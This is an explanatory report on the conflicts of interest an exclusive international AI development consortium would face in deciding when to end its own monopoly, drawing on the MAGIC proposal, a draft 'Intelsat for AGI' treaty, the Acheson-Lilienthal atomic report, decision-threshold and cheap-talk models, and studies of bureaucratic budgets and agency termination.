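# Conflicts of interest when an exclusive international AI consortium decides when its own monopoly ends

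## What an exclusive AI consortium is and how its exclusivity could end

An exclusive international AI consortium is a hypothetical body that would hold the sole legal right, granted by a treaty among a group of governments, to develop artificial intelligence above a set level of capability or computing power. Everyone else, including companies and national laboratories, would have to stay below that level. The argument for a consortium is that developers in a race cut corners on safety, while a single developer could slow down or stop without a rival overtaking it. This argument supports a monopoly while the danger lasts, so at some point somebody has to judge that the danger has passed, or that people have learned to manage it, and let others in.

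The consortium would know more than anyone about whether that point had come, because it would have the only models above the line, the test results, and many of the people able to interpret them. It would also lose its monopoly by saying that the point had come. Its leaders, its staff and the governments behind it could each have their own reasons to say so too late, or in some circumstances too early, and outsiders would struggle to tell a self-interested judgment from an honest one.

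Exclusivity is the consortium's sole right, together with the ban on everyone else that enforces it. Opening is the end of exclusivity, and certification is the formal finding that the conditions for opening hold. Early opening ends exclusivity while the world still needs it. Other developers then start building systems that nobody can yet control, and copies of a dangerous model are hard to recall. Late opening keeps exclusivity after the need has gone, so the public forgoes what competing developers would have produced, and a great deal of power stays in one place for no good reason.

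Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Here the member states are the principal and the consortium is the agent. Problems arise when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. A private stake is whatever a decision-maker gains or loses from a decision, personally or institutionally, apart from its effect on the public. A director whose post would disappear when the monopoly ends has a private stake. A finance ministry that draws dividends from the monopoly has one too, so the principal's motives also need watching. A private stake does not make someone dishonest, but that director's claim that "we must keep the monopoly a little longer" is weaker evidence than the same claim from someone with nothing to lose.

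### MAGIC, a monopoly without an ending

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a particularly strict version of the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most or all of the economically valuable work people do, though definitions differ. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI developer, and a global moratorium would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, per training run, and wanted governments to make cloud-computing companies refuse larger jobs. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would be unaffected.

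A fixed limit of this sort becomes less effective because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so each year a more capable model fits under it. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose lowering the threshold over time, which would extend MAGIC's monopoly to smaller and smaller training runs.

The proposal sets out how MAGIC's own research would proceed. MAGIC would begin with models that match existing ones and are "provably safe", then slowly extend their abilities if that worked. If the proof failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. MAGIC would make that judgement itself. The proposal gives no end date for the moratorium on the rest of the world, and no condition or procedure for lifting it.

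MAGIC's secrecy makes this gap more serious. Its scientists would work in compartments on an isolated network, under non-disclosure agreements with prison for breaking them, and non-compete clauses would bind them after they left. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from signatory countries. There are sound security reasons for all of this, but a member government asking whether the monopoly was still necessary would depend on MAGIC for nearly everything it knew. Hausenloy and colleagues include conflicts of interest among the things to check when selecting individual researchers, but they do not discuss the institution's own conflict.

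### The draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, comes with a plain-English draft treaty that, unlike MAGIC, has clauses for ending the project. MacAskill took the project's name and much of its design from Intelsat, the treaty monopoly in satellite communications that came to favour its own privatisation. The draft deserves attention for its end clauses, even though MacAskill described the specifics as "almost certainly off-base" and Forethought, the research organisation that published the note, does not plan to pursue the work.

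Nine countries would found the project: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Members would promise not to train any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's figure, unless the project approved the run and could verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. The project could therefore relax its exclusivity by approving runs case by case.

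The treaty would be interim. "Definitive arrangements" would have to follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. "If necessary", an expert committee would decide when a system had met this definition. The overview of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) gives part of the reasoning for an interim treaty. It says that after a large enough burst of progress, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government, which is a reason not to fix its constitution permanently at the start.

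This is weaker than a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date or when a stated condition is met. The members must agree on something definitive by the deadline, but they could comply by making the monopoly permanent. The draft also has no rule for what happens if they reach no agreement.

Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block any amendment alone, and together with all the other founders it would have 67 per cent, just enough to pass one. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the treaty text does not. A two-thirds vote is also needed for a list of "major decisions", including which company builds AGI, whether to release a model, and whether a non-member is in good standing. The list does not include setting the computing threshold or appointing the expert committee, so a simple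 majority is apparently enough for both, and the United States has a simple majority by itself.

### A date, a condition or a decision

Exclusivity could end on a fixed date, when a condition is met, or when politicians decide that it should. A fixed date leaves the least room for judgement once the treaty is in force, but negotiators must choose it before they know how the technology will develop. A date such as 2045 could turn out to be far too late or dangerously early.

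Ending exclusivity when a condition is met ties the ending to what people care about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until proper safeguards are in place, potentially for decades. That agreement is a ban with no privileged developer, so no monopolist profits from delay, but a consortium whose treaty set the same condition would.

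The third route appears in *Taking control* (2023), another statement of the MAGIC plan. It allows innovation to go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have determined that it would be safe and beneficial. This is flexible and at least involves people from outside the consortium, but it leaves open which leaders would decide, how many of them, and on whose evidence. If the evidence comes from MAGIC, the leaders may only be approving MAGIC's own finding.

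Under MacAskill's draft, the interim arrangement ends five years after the year in which the committee places the arrival of AGI, or in 2045, whichever is earlier. Suppose AGI arrives in 2028. If the committee acknowledges this, the arrangement ends in 2033. If it insists on a stricter reading and places the arrival in 2031, the arrangement ends in 2036. If it never finds that AGI has arrived, the arrangement lasts until 2045. The 2045 backstop limits how much anyone can gain by stalling, but in this example it still allows the monopoly to last twelve years too long.

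The definition is one of several other points that leave room for discretion. People could argue at length over whether a system that still fails at a few tasks can do "essentially all" of them. "More cheaply" is a stranger test, because a sole supplier sets its own prices. Unless the committee looked at costs instead, a project could charge enough for its systems to keep them from meeting the definition for years. Exclusivity has already depended on a definition of AGI in business, where a contract clause gave OpenAI the power to declare AGI and end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

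The choice of tests leaves as much discretion. MAGIC's standard is proof, and a consortium that wanted to stay exclusive could wait for proof almost indefinitely. Under MacAskill's draft, "safe" means in part that developers have tested a model extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and an impatient consortium could meet that standard by producing enough documentation. A condition can also hold for years before anyone convenes the committee, and the words "if necessary" do not specify who decides that it is necessary.

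The computing threshold is the easiest point to overlook. MacAskill's draft lets the project change it as knowledge and algorithms improve. Raising it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP would let everyone run training jobs ten times larger, without any finding that this had become safe. Lowering it would extend the monopoly to smaller training runs. The project could therefore loosen or extend its monopoly without certifying anything, and safeguards that apply only to the formal certificate would not cover these changes.

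One modest remedy is to plan how the consortium's exclusivity will end before the consortium is founded. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a project under the US government alone, lists planning for the world after AGI "from the beginning" among its priorities. The advice carries over well to a consortium, because before it exists, nobody has a job there to protect, and governments know less about which of them will benefit from delaying the end of its monopoly.

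### The atomic ancestor

Five consultants to the US State Department once proposed a very similar arrangement for atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, recommended an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would have a monopoly on the dangerous activities: mining uranium, making bomb material, and research on explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence.

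The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed a monopoly partly because it would make cheating obvious. If any nation may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors have to work out what each mine is for. If only the international Authority may mine, a mine run by anyone else is a "red light" whatever its owners say it is for. A ban on large training runs outside the consortium works the same way, because any such run is a violation regardless of its purpose.

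Barnard and colleagues also explained why the controller had to be a developer, the dual role from which the conflict of interest arises. A body that only policed others would soon "not know enough to be able to recognize new elements of danger". Their example was the uranium separation plant at Oak Ridge. Such plants were easy to spot because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but no law of nature required this, and the people guarding against atomic war had to be the first to learn of a smaller method. They therefore gave the Authority the task "continually to reexamine the boundary between dangerous and non-dangerous activities", which they expected to shift in both directions.

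*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* does not settle who would decide where the boundary goes after a re-examination. Its chapter on organisation lists the possibilities: some changes might need the approval of individual nations, some only that of a UN organ such as the Security Council, and some the Authority could make by administrative action. The consultants considered this a difficult problem and left it to whoever would write the charter. They did want a body, perhaps the Security Council itself, to oversee the Authority as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American agencies.

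The line soon proved hard to explain. The consultants had classed some reactors as safe because their fuel was "denatured", or treated so that it could not readily be used in a bomb. A follow-up statement to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* corrected public misunderstanding of how much safety denaturing gave, and attributed the confusion to secrecy, which kept the government from publishing the technical facts. An AI consortium would have the same difficulty explaining any claim about what is safe if it guarded its results as closely as MAGIC.

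The reasoning is similar in the two cases, but most other things differ. Governments never created the Authority, so it provides no evidence of how such a body behaves. Its monopoly was also not meant to end. Activities would leave the monopoly one at a time, and the consultants estimated that the Authority would keep about half of all atomic power in any case. The Authority would have lost little by giving up one type of reactor, whereas an AI consortium would lose the privilege that defines it by opening, so the temptation to misjudge when to open is probably stronger.

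### The position in December 2026

No AI consortium of this kind exists, and governments are discussing something milder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. Such a body would supervise AI developers but not develop AI itself. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is seeking a G20 agreement in 2027. It also reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. If the institute is right, nobody could yet write the test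 that a condition for ending exclusivity would require.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for shared limits across the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They credited competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power and did not propose a monopoly. A commentary with the same title (Downes, 2026) quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold.

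Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested it a week earlier and published the company's scores. She also pointed out that the post leaves out where the first limit should sit, who would check that laboratories kept to it, and what would happen to one that did not. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is about right if each laboratory judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if someone outside the laboratories judges them.

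## How a private stake moves the decision to open

A small model helps estimate how large a private stake must be to change the decision. Suppose opening is either safe or unsafe, and the certifier (whoever makes the formal finding) can only estimate which. Let p be the probability that opening is safe. Opening when it is unsafe does harm H. Staying closed when opening would have been safe does harm D, the value of what other developers would have produced. The two correct decisions do no harm.

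Opening then has an expected cost of (1 − p)H, and staying closed has an expected cost of pD. A certifier who cares only about the public opens when staying closed costs more, which works out as

p > H / (H + D).

Pauker and Kassirer derived the same rule for medical decisions. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. With D in place of B, this is the formula above. Just as a doctor needs a surer diagnosis before prescribing a drug with terrible side effects, the consortium needs surer evidence before opening a more dangerous technology.

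Now give the certifier a private benefit b from staying closed, which might come from budgets, careers, the avoidance of blame, or revenue. If the certifier gains from opening instead, b is negative. Let w be the weight it gives to public harm relative to its own benefit. It opens when w(1 − p)H is less than wpD − b, or

p > (H + b/w) / (H + D).

The stake affects the decision only through the ratio b/w, so caring little about the public does the same damage as having a large private benefit. A certifier with b = 5 and w = 0.5 behaves the same as one with b = 10 and w = 1.

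### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and only the pattern matters. Let H = 90, D = 10 and w = 1. Suppose the odds of safety start at 1:1 and double each year as research goes well. Over the next five years they rise to 2:1, 4:1, 8:1, 16:1 and 32:1, or probabilities of about 0.67, 0.80, 0.89, 0.94 and 0.97. The certifier applies the rule once a year and opens the first time p is above its bar.

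| Private benefit from staying closed (b) | Bar for p | Odds of safety required | When it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 | 0 | any | year 0 |
| −20 | 0.70 | above 7:3 | year 2 |
| 0 | 0.90 | above 9:1 | year 4 |
| 5 | 0.95 | above 19:1 | year 5 |
| 9 | 0.99 | above 99:1 | year 7 |
| 10 | 1.00 | no odds suffice | never |

A stake of 5 delays opening by only one year. But raising the stake from 9 to 10 turns a three-year delay into a permanent monopoly, because opening would then require more than certainty, which no evidence can provide. A rule that cut a stake from 10 to 9 would therefore do far more good than one that cut it from 5 to 4.

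In the example, a stake of wD, here 10, is enough to block opening whatever the evidence, while forcing opening whatever the evidence takes a stake of wH in the other direction, here 90. Staying closed too long does at most harm D, so a private gain of wD is enough to outweigh it even when opening is certainly safe. A certifier who wants to open recklessly has to disregard H. The case for having a consortium rests on H being much larger than D, so wherever that case is good, preventing opening altogether takes a much smaller stake than guaranteeing it.

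Opening too early can still be the worse error. With b = −20, the certifier opens in year 2, when the chance of disaster is one in five. The expected harm is 18, compared with 8 from staying closed. If the certifier never opens, the public loses at most 10.

### Why the member states cannot simply ask for p

If the member states knew p, they could apply the unbiased rule themselves and the consortium's stake would hardly matter. They could ask the consortium, but its answer would be what economists call cheap talk, a message that the sender can send without penalty and the listener cannot check.

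Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled what such messages can convey. In their model, a sender knows a number, a receiver acts on the sender's report, and the two want somewhat different actions. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would misstate the number to get the action it prefers, so the receiver doesn't believe them. The sender can in effect reveal only which of several ranges the number falls in. The messages are more informative when the two want similar actions, and they convey nothing if the two differ enough.

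Suppose that b = 5 and the true p is 0.93. The member states would want to open and the consortium would not, so the consortium would report a p below 0.90. It would do the same for every p up to 0.95, so the states learn only whether p is above or below 0.95. They can trust "open", because a body that profits from staying closed has no reason to exaggerate the case for opening. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) makes the same argument about foreign policy: a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can give a leader information that a neutral adviser's cannot. The states learn much less from "wait", because the consortium would say it at a p of 0.30 as well as at 0.93.

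A consortium that wants to open early has more trouble convincing the states. With b = −20, it recommends opening whenever p is above 0.70. If the states initially consider every value of p equally likely, they can infer from the recommendation only that p lies between 0.70 and 1, with an average of 0.85. Their own threshold for opening is 0.90, so they ignore the recommendation, even when p is actually 0.99. Telling them that p is 0.99 would not help, because the consortium would claim the same if p were 0.71.

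Certification is a decision about when to act, and the consortium could repeat its advice every month. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016) studied this case in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*. In their simplest example, the right moment lies somewhere between time 1 and time 2. The agent knows the right moment but prefers to act an eighth of a unit later. If it can speak only once, at the start, it can credibly convey only whether the right moment comes before or after 1¾. If it can speak at any time, it says "wait" until its preferred moment and then says "act". The principal then learns that the right moment passed an eighth of a unit ago, but she cannot go back, so she acts at once.

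This no longer works if the agent has the opposite bias and wants to act too early. If the agent says "act" an eighth too early, the principal waits out the missing eighth. The agent foresees this and has a reason to speak even sooner, so its timing stops being reliable.

In a 2015 working paper, Grenadier and colleagues conclude that a principal never gains by delegating a decision to an agent biased towards delay, and they use plant closures as the example. A consortium that prefers late opening and is asked to wind up its own monopoly is in much the same position as a plant manager asked when to shut the plant. This gives the member states a reason to keep the formal decision. Keeping it does not remove the delay, though, because the states would still be waiting for the consortium's advice.

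In the same example, the principal also stops listening at 1⅞ and acts without a recommendation, and she does so sooner when the agent's bias is stronger. This resembles a treaty with a fixed final date, but the analogy is poor because, in the example, acting too early is no worse than acting too late by the same amount. Member states that opened without evidence would risk H. If they knew only that the odds were even, they would stay closed under the unbiased rule.

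Independent information helps more. Grenadier and colleagues added to their model a chance that the principal discovers the truth from another source. She may then act at a better time on her own, and the agent speaks up sooner because it gains less by stalling. Exclusivity removes most of this benefit, because the ban outlaws any rival laboratory with comparable systems that could contradict the consortium. In MAGIC, the strict version of the plan, Hausenloy and colleagues would have outside safety research concentrate on fundamental technical problems, while *Taking control* suggests that MAGIC itself could develop evaluations. The member states would then rely on the consortium to report how it performed on tests it had developed itself.

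Even a consortium with no private stake in the timing might give bad advice. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision-maker wants but fears looking biased. If that fear is strong enough, the adviser conveys no information. The directors of such a consortium, repeatedly accused of clinging to power, might recommend opening a year before they thought it was right.

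### Prudent delay and self-interested delay

The simple rule suits a decision that has to be final. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that the rule gives the right threshold for treatment when no further diagnostic information is available. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a middle range of probabilities in which the doctor should run a test before choosing. That middle range is relevant to a consortium because it can nearly always run another test before it decides.

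The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. It arises when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and opening would usually involve all three. Bernanke, in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), gives the corresponding rule that a company should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), found by simulation that under quite ordinary assumptions a company may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

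The worked example changes a good deal if waiting can reveal that opening is unsafe. Suppose the consortium runs a yearly test, which it always passes if opening is safe and passes half the time if opening is unsafe, so each pass doubles the odds that opening is safe. Suppose also that D = 10 is the harm from ten more years of exclusivity, so each needless year does a harm of 1. In year 4 the odds are 16:1, and a certifier following the simple rule would open. Waiting another year would do a harm of about 0.9 on average. But there is a one-in-seventeen chance that opening is unsafe, and the next test would catch half of those cases, averting a harm of 90 each time, or about 2.6 on average. Waiting is therefore better in years 4 and 5, and an unbiased certifier opens in year 6. That is a year later than the certifier with b = 5 who followed the simple rule, so anyone judging by the dates would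 accuse the unbiased certifier instead of the biased one.

Slow research can also look like bias. If the odds double every two years instead of every year, an unbiased certifier using the simple rule opens in year 7, the same year as a certifier with b = 9 under the faster schedule. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if they knew how fast safety research ought to go, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured this. The paper models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57, which takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to it. If the research were half as productive, it would take at least 34 months. Unlike Gan's company, a consortium would have no rival close behind, but it could cite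 the same uncertainty whenever it asked for more time.

Honest disagreement about values can also look like a private stake. A certifier with H = 90, D = 10 and b = 5 has a bar of 0.95, and so does one with no private stake who thinks H is 95 and D is 5. They would make the same decision at every value of p, so nobody could tell from their decisions alone which one had the stake.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, found this difficulty in the regulation of medicines. Carpenter modelled an agency that had not been captured, meaning that it had not come to serve the industry it regulated instead of the public. The agency learned about a drug's dangers as trial results came in and could not easily take back an approval. It kept waiting even after a drug's apparent benefits exceeded its apparent dangers. It also approved drugs sooner for firms that submitted more applications,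 sometimes even when their safety reputations were below average, because it was less uncertain about them. Carpenter concluded that the evidence people commonly cite for capture is often "observationally equivalent" to evidence for other explanations. The modelled agency has its own stake, its reputation for protecting the public, so the model does not show how an agency with no private stake would behave. It does show that slowness and favouritism do not establish who benefits from them.

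Waiting is also not always prudent. Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption reveals them sooner, and that this argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. A consortium that kept its systems in the laboratory for ten years "to study their effects on society" would therefore have a weak excuse. The argument is much less convincing for a dangerous model that outsiders could copy, since nobody could reverse its release. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) favours gradual adoption when society can learn about the risks over time. A consortium could approximate this by raising the computing threshold in steps.

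In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people now alive, who may die before the benefits arrive if superintelligence is delayed. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of the model, he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In this report's terms, his D is very large. If D were 90 instead of 10, the bar would fall from 0.90 to 0.50 and the unbiased certifier would open in year 1.

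The length of a delay is therefore poor evidence of motive. It is more useful to ask what the consortium expects to learn from another year, and which result would lead it to open. Whatever its motives, a consortium that cannot name such a result cannot justify the delay by what it might learn.

### What the model leaves out

An unsafe opening would also harm the consortium's leaders. Suppose they add a personal loss of 90 to the public H of 90. With b = −20, their bar rises from 0.70 to about 0.84, which makes them less reckless. With b = 0, their bar is about 0.95, which is higher than the public interest requires. With b = 10, it stays at 1.00. Fear for their own safety therefore protects against early opening, but it does nothing about a stake large enough to block opening.

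H may also rise over time. If AI becomes more capable while the consortium deliberates, an unsafe opening may do more damage each year. Doubling H to 180 raises the unbiased bar to about 0.95 and delays opening until year 5, even without a private stake.

The largest simplification is to assume a single certifier. A director may lose a post when exclusivity ends, while an engineer in the same organisation may expect a much better salary from a new competitor. Suppose the members of a five-person board have private benefits of −20, 0, 0, 5 and 10. If opening takes three votes, the board opens in year 4, as an unbiased certifier would. If opening has to be unanimous, the member with a stake of 10 can keep the monopoly going for ever. Weighted votes shift the outcome again. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, only the American b would matter on anything a simple majority could settle.

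## Budgets, jobs and the survival of organisations

The consortium's most obvious private benefit from keeping its monopoly is its budget. If member states fund it because nobody else may do the work, ending the monopoly puts that money and the jobs it pays for at risk. This is the main reason to expect the monopoly to end late, and it can cause delay even if everyone involved is honest.

People who want their organisation to survive can sincerely believe in its work, as the US Federal Energy Administration illustrates. Congress created it in 1974, after the oil embargo, as a temporary agency due to expire in mid-1976. In April 1976 its head, Frank Zarb, gave a speech comparing the country's challenges to those of 1776. *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (Washington Monthly, 1976) quoted the speech with some irony, but described the agency as full of people who "simply believe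 in the importance of what they are doing". Congress extended the agency, then moved its work into the new Department of Energy in 1977. An AI consortium would probably attract people who think advanced AI is unusually dangerous, so its staff might still see reasons for caution after most outsiders had stopped, even if their own salaries were safe.

### Large budgets or interesting work

The best-known theory of official self-interest comes from the economist William Niskanen, who assumed in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget. As The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013) describes the model, a sponsor, such as a legislature, pays the bureau a lump sum for everything it produces. The bureau knows what its output costs, but the sponsor does not. Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize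 their Budgets*, which disputes the theory, explains that the bureau finds the largest output that costs just less than it is worth to the sponsor and exaggerates the cost of producing any less.

For a consortium, the output could be years of exclusivity. As an invented example, suppose the first year is worth 19 to the member states, the second 17, the third 15 and so on, because the most urgent safety work comes first. Suppose also that each year really costs 12.

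| Years of exclusivity | Total value to members | True total cost | Net gain to members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 48 | 16 |
| 6 | 84 | 72 | 12 |
| 8 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 9 | 99 | 108 | −9 |

The members gain most if the programme stops after four years. A consortium that wants the largest budget prefers eight years, because its budget is then 96 instead of 48. It could tell the members that even a four-year programme would cost 64, because the data centres have to be paid for however briefly they run. The members would then see no advantage in the shorter programme and might agree to the longer one, which leaves them no better off than if they had never founded the consortium. When the value and cost of each additional unit follow straight lines, as they do here, Niskanen's bureau produces exactly twice the amount that is best for the sponsor, provided the last unit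 is still worth something to the sponsor.

The theory also predicts that the consortium would try to widen its monopoly, for example by lowering the computing threshold so that more of the world's AI research had to take place inside it. An exclusive consortium rules out two of Niskanen's remedies, competition between bureaus and the use of private firms, either of which would let the sponsor compare prices.

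The weak point of Niskanen's model is its assumption that the sponsor is easy to fool. He first treated the sponsor as passive, and later allowed its officers to pursue their own interests. Miller and Moe argued that legislators can bargain too, for instance by hiding how much they would be willing to pay. A consortium's member states could ask for separate prices for two, four and eight years, and hire accountants to check the answers. The accountants would be less able to judge how much safety a fifth year would add.

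The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy disputed the idea that senior officials want to maximise their budgets. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that a bigger budget does little for the people at the top of a bureau. They do most of the work of fighting for it, while much of the money goes to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies. In his account, senior officials want interesting work in a small, collegial unit close to the centre of power. They therefore "shape" their bureau by handing routine work, and the large budgets attached to it, to somebody else. As evidence, he pointed to the British reform that began in 1988, when senior civil servants went along with moving most government staff into separate executive agencies, a change that budget-maximisers should have fought.

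Dunleavy's theory gives a less definite prediction for a consortium than Niskanen's does. Much of the budget would go on chips and electricity, and according to Dunleavy this kind of spending should matter little to a director. But in AI research the chips make the work interesting, so a director who cared nothing for budgets might still fight to keep the world's largest computers. The leaders would probably be glad to hand over the inspection of other people's data centres. They might even accept the end of the monopoly if they could continue their research alongside new competitors, but they would resist it if it turned the consortium into a licensing office.

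MAGIC's researchers would work in strictly compartmentalised teams under threat of prison, and those who love open scientific discussion might want to end that arrangement early. On Dunleavy's theory, the important question about any plan to open up the monopoly is what work the director would do afterwards.

A monopolist might also produce too little. Dunleavy's later review, *The bureaucracy as an interest group* (2019), notes that some early models predicted "radical undersupply", with officials keeping a service scarce to make access to it valuable. A consortium could do this by releasing very few of the systems it had found to be safe. Governments and companies would then have to seek its favour to get access, and the short list of safe systems would look like evidence that the world was not ready for the monopoly to end.

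*The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected tests of Niskanen's theory, with mixed results. Bureaus do usually ask for more money than they had the year before. There was much less evidence that officials in growing bureaus earn more or are promoted faster, which is a problem for the theory if officials want large budgets to advance their careers. Niskanen partly revised his theory in the same volume, arguing that bureaus maximise their discretionary budget, the part left over after paying the minimum cost of what the sponsor expects. A consortium that behaved this way might spend the surplus on comfortable offices and favourite projects, and it would still lose the surplus if ending its monopoly gave the members something to compare it with.

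Growth in spending is by itself poor evidence that officials seek bigger budgets. A health department can grow because voters want more health care or because its officials want a bigger department. In *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, a chapter in Blais and Dion's book, Kiewiet recalls that many observers first attributed the growth of government to rising affluence and a desire for social progress.

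In a 1996 survey by the political scientist Julie Dolan, reported in Government Executive (2002), senior federal executives wanted more spending than the public did on only two of 15 US government programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 per cent of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the executives. This counts against the idea that officials simply like large government. It is weaker evidence about self-interest, because Social Security was not part of most of the executives' own budgets.

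Niskanen's theory is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because officials vary in how much they care about money and many sponsors are harder to fool than he assumed. An exclusive consortium would still fit his assumptions unusually well. It would be the only supplier, and outsiders could hardly value its output and could not compare its costs with anyone else's.

### How often organisations end

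If officials protected their organisations successfully, few organisations would close. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by comparing lists of US federal organisations from 1923 and 1973. Of the 175 on the earlier list, 27 had gone by 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports this as a loss of 15 per cent. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) gives it as 27 out of 421, a much lower rate, but the 421 includes organisations that appear only on the 1973 list and so could not have been counted as closed.

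Kaufman's method missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, so it made agencies look more durable than they were. Lewis avoided this problem by following every agency that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in its official manual. He left out advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of the 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997, which is 59 per cent, although the article gives 62 per cent.

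Lewis then used a Cox model, the standard statistical method for survival data, to estimate what raised or lowered an agency's risk of ending in a given year. The risk was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies that Congress had created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order.

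Lewis's estimates also imply that agencies designed to be temporary had more than three times the usual risk of termination, which is encouraging for the use of sunset clauses. Surprisingly, having a separate line in the federal budget did not clearly protect an agency, and neither did having a larger budget, among the agencies for which Lewis had figures.

Lewis, however, counted an agency as ended if it lost its name, its place in government and some of its functions, even when most of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. A consortium could also end by Lewis's definition while a successor took over its laboratories and exclusive rights, which would leave outsiders no freer to build advanced AI.

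Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), found that an agency's risk of termination during its first 50 years is highest at about five years. If a consortium followed the same pattern, and its safety research took ten or fifteen years, the members would have to end its monopoly after its risk of termination had peaked.

Boin and colleagues studied 63 organisations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, most of which the government created in a hurry during the Depression. About half had ended within 12 years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Democrats, who had created the organisations, also abolished 83 per cent of those that ended, so political opposition does not fully explain the closures. Eleven of the organisations had a sunset clause. These lasted 21.6 years on average, which is long for organisations that were supposed to expire, but shorter than the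 average of 29.8 years for the rest. The comparison does not allow for other differences between the two groups.

International organisations die fairly often too. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, report that study's figures as 218 out of 561, or 39 per cent. Major organisations die less often. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 such deaths in the two centuries since 1815.

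Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organisations with large and varied memberships were more likely to survive. MacAskill's draft treaty has nine founders, all fairly rich and friendly with one another, so by this measure his project would be more fragile than the United Nations. The political turnover that ends American agencies would probably threaten it less, since nine governments rarely change hands at the same time. But one member would hold most of the votes and might well provide most of the funding. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, report that the organisation dies after one in six withdrawals. They argue that an organisation can usually survive one departure, but is in danger when several members leave and take a large share of the funding with them.

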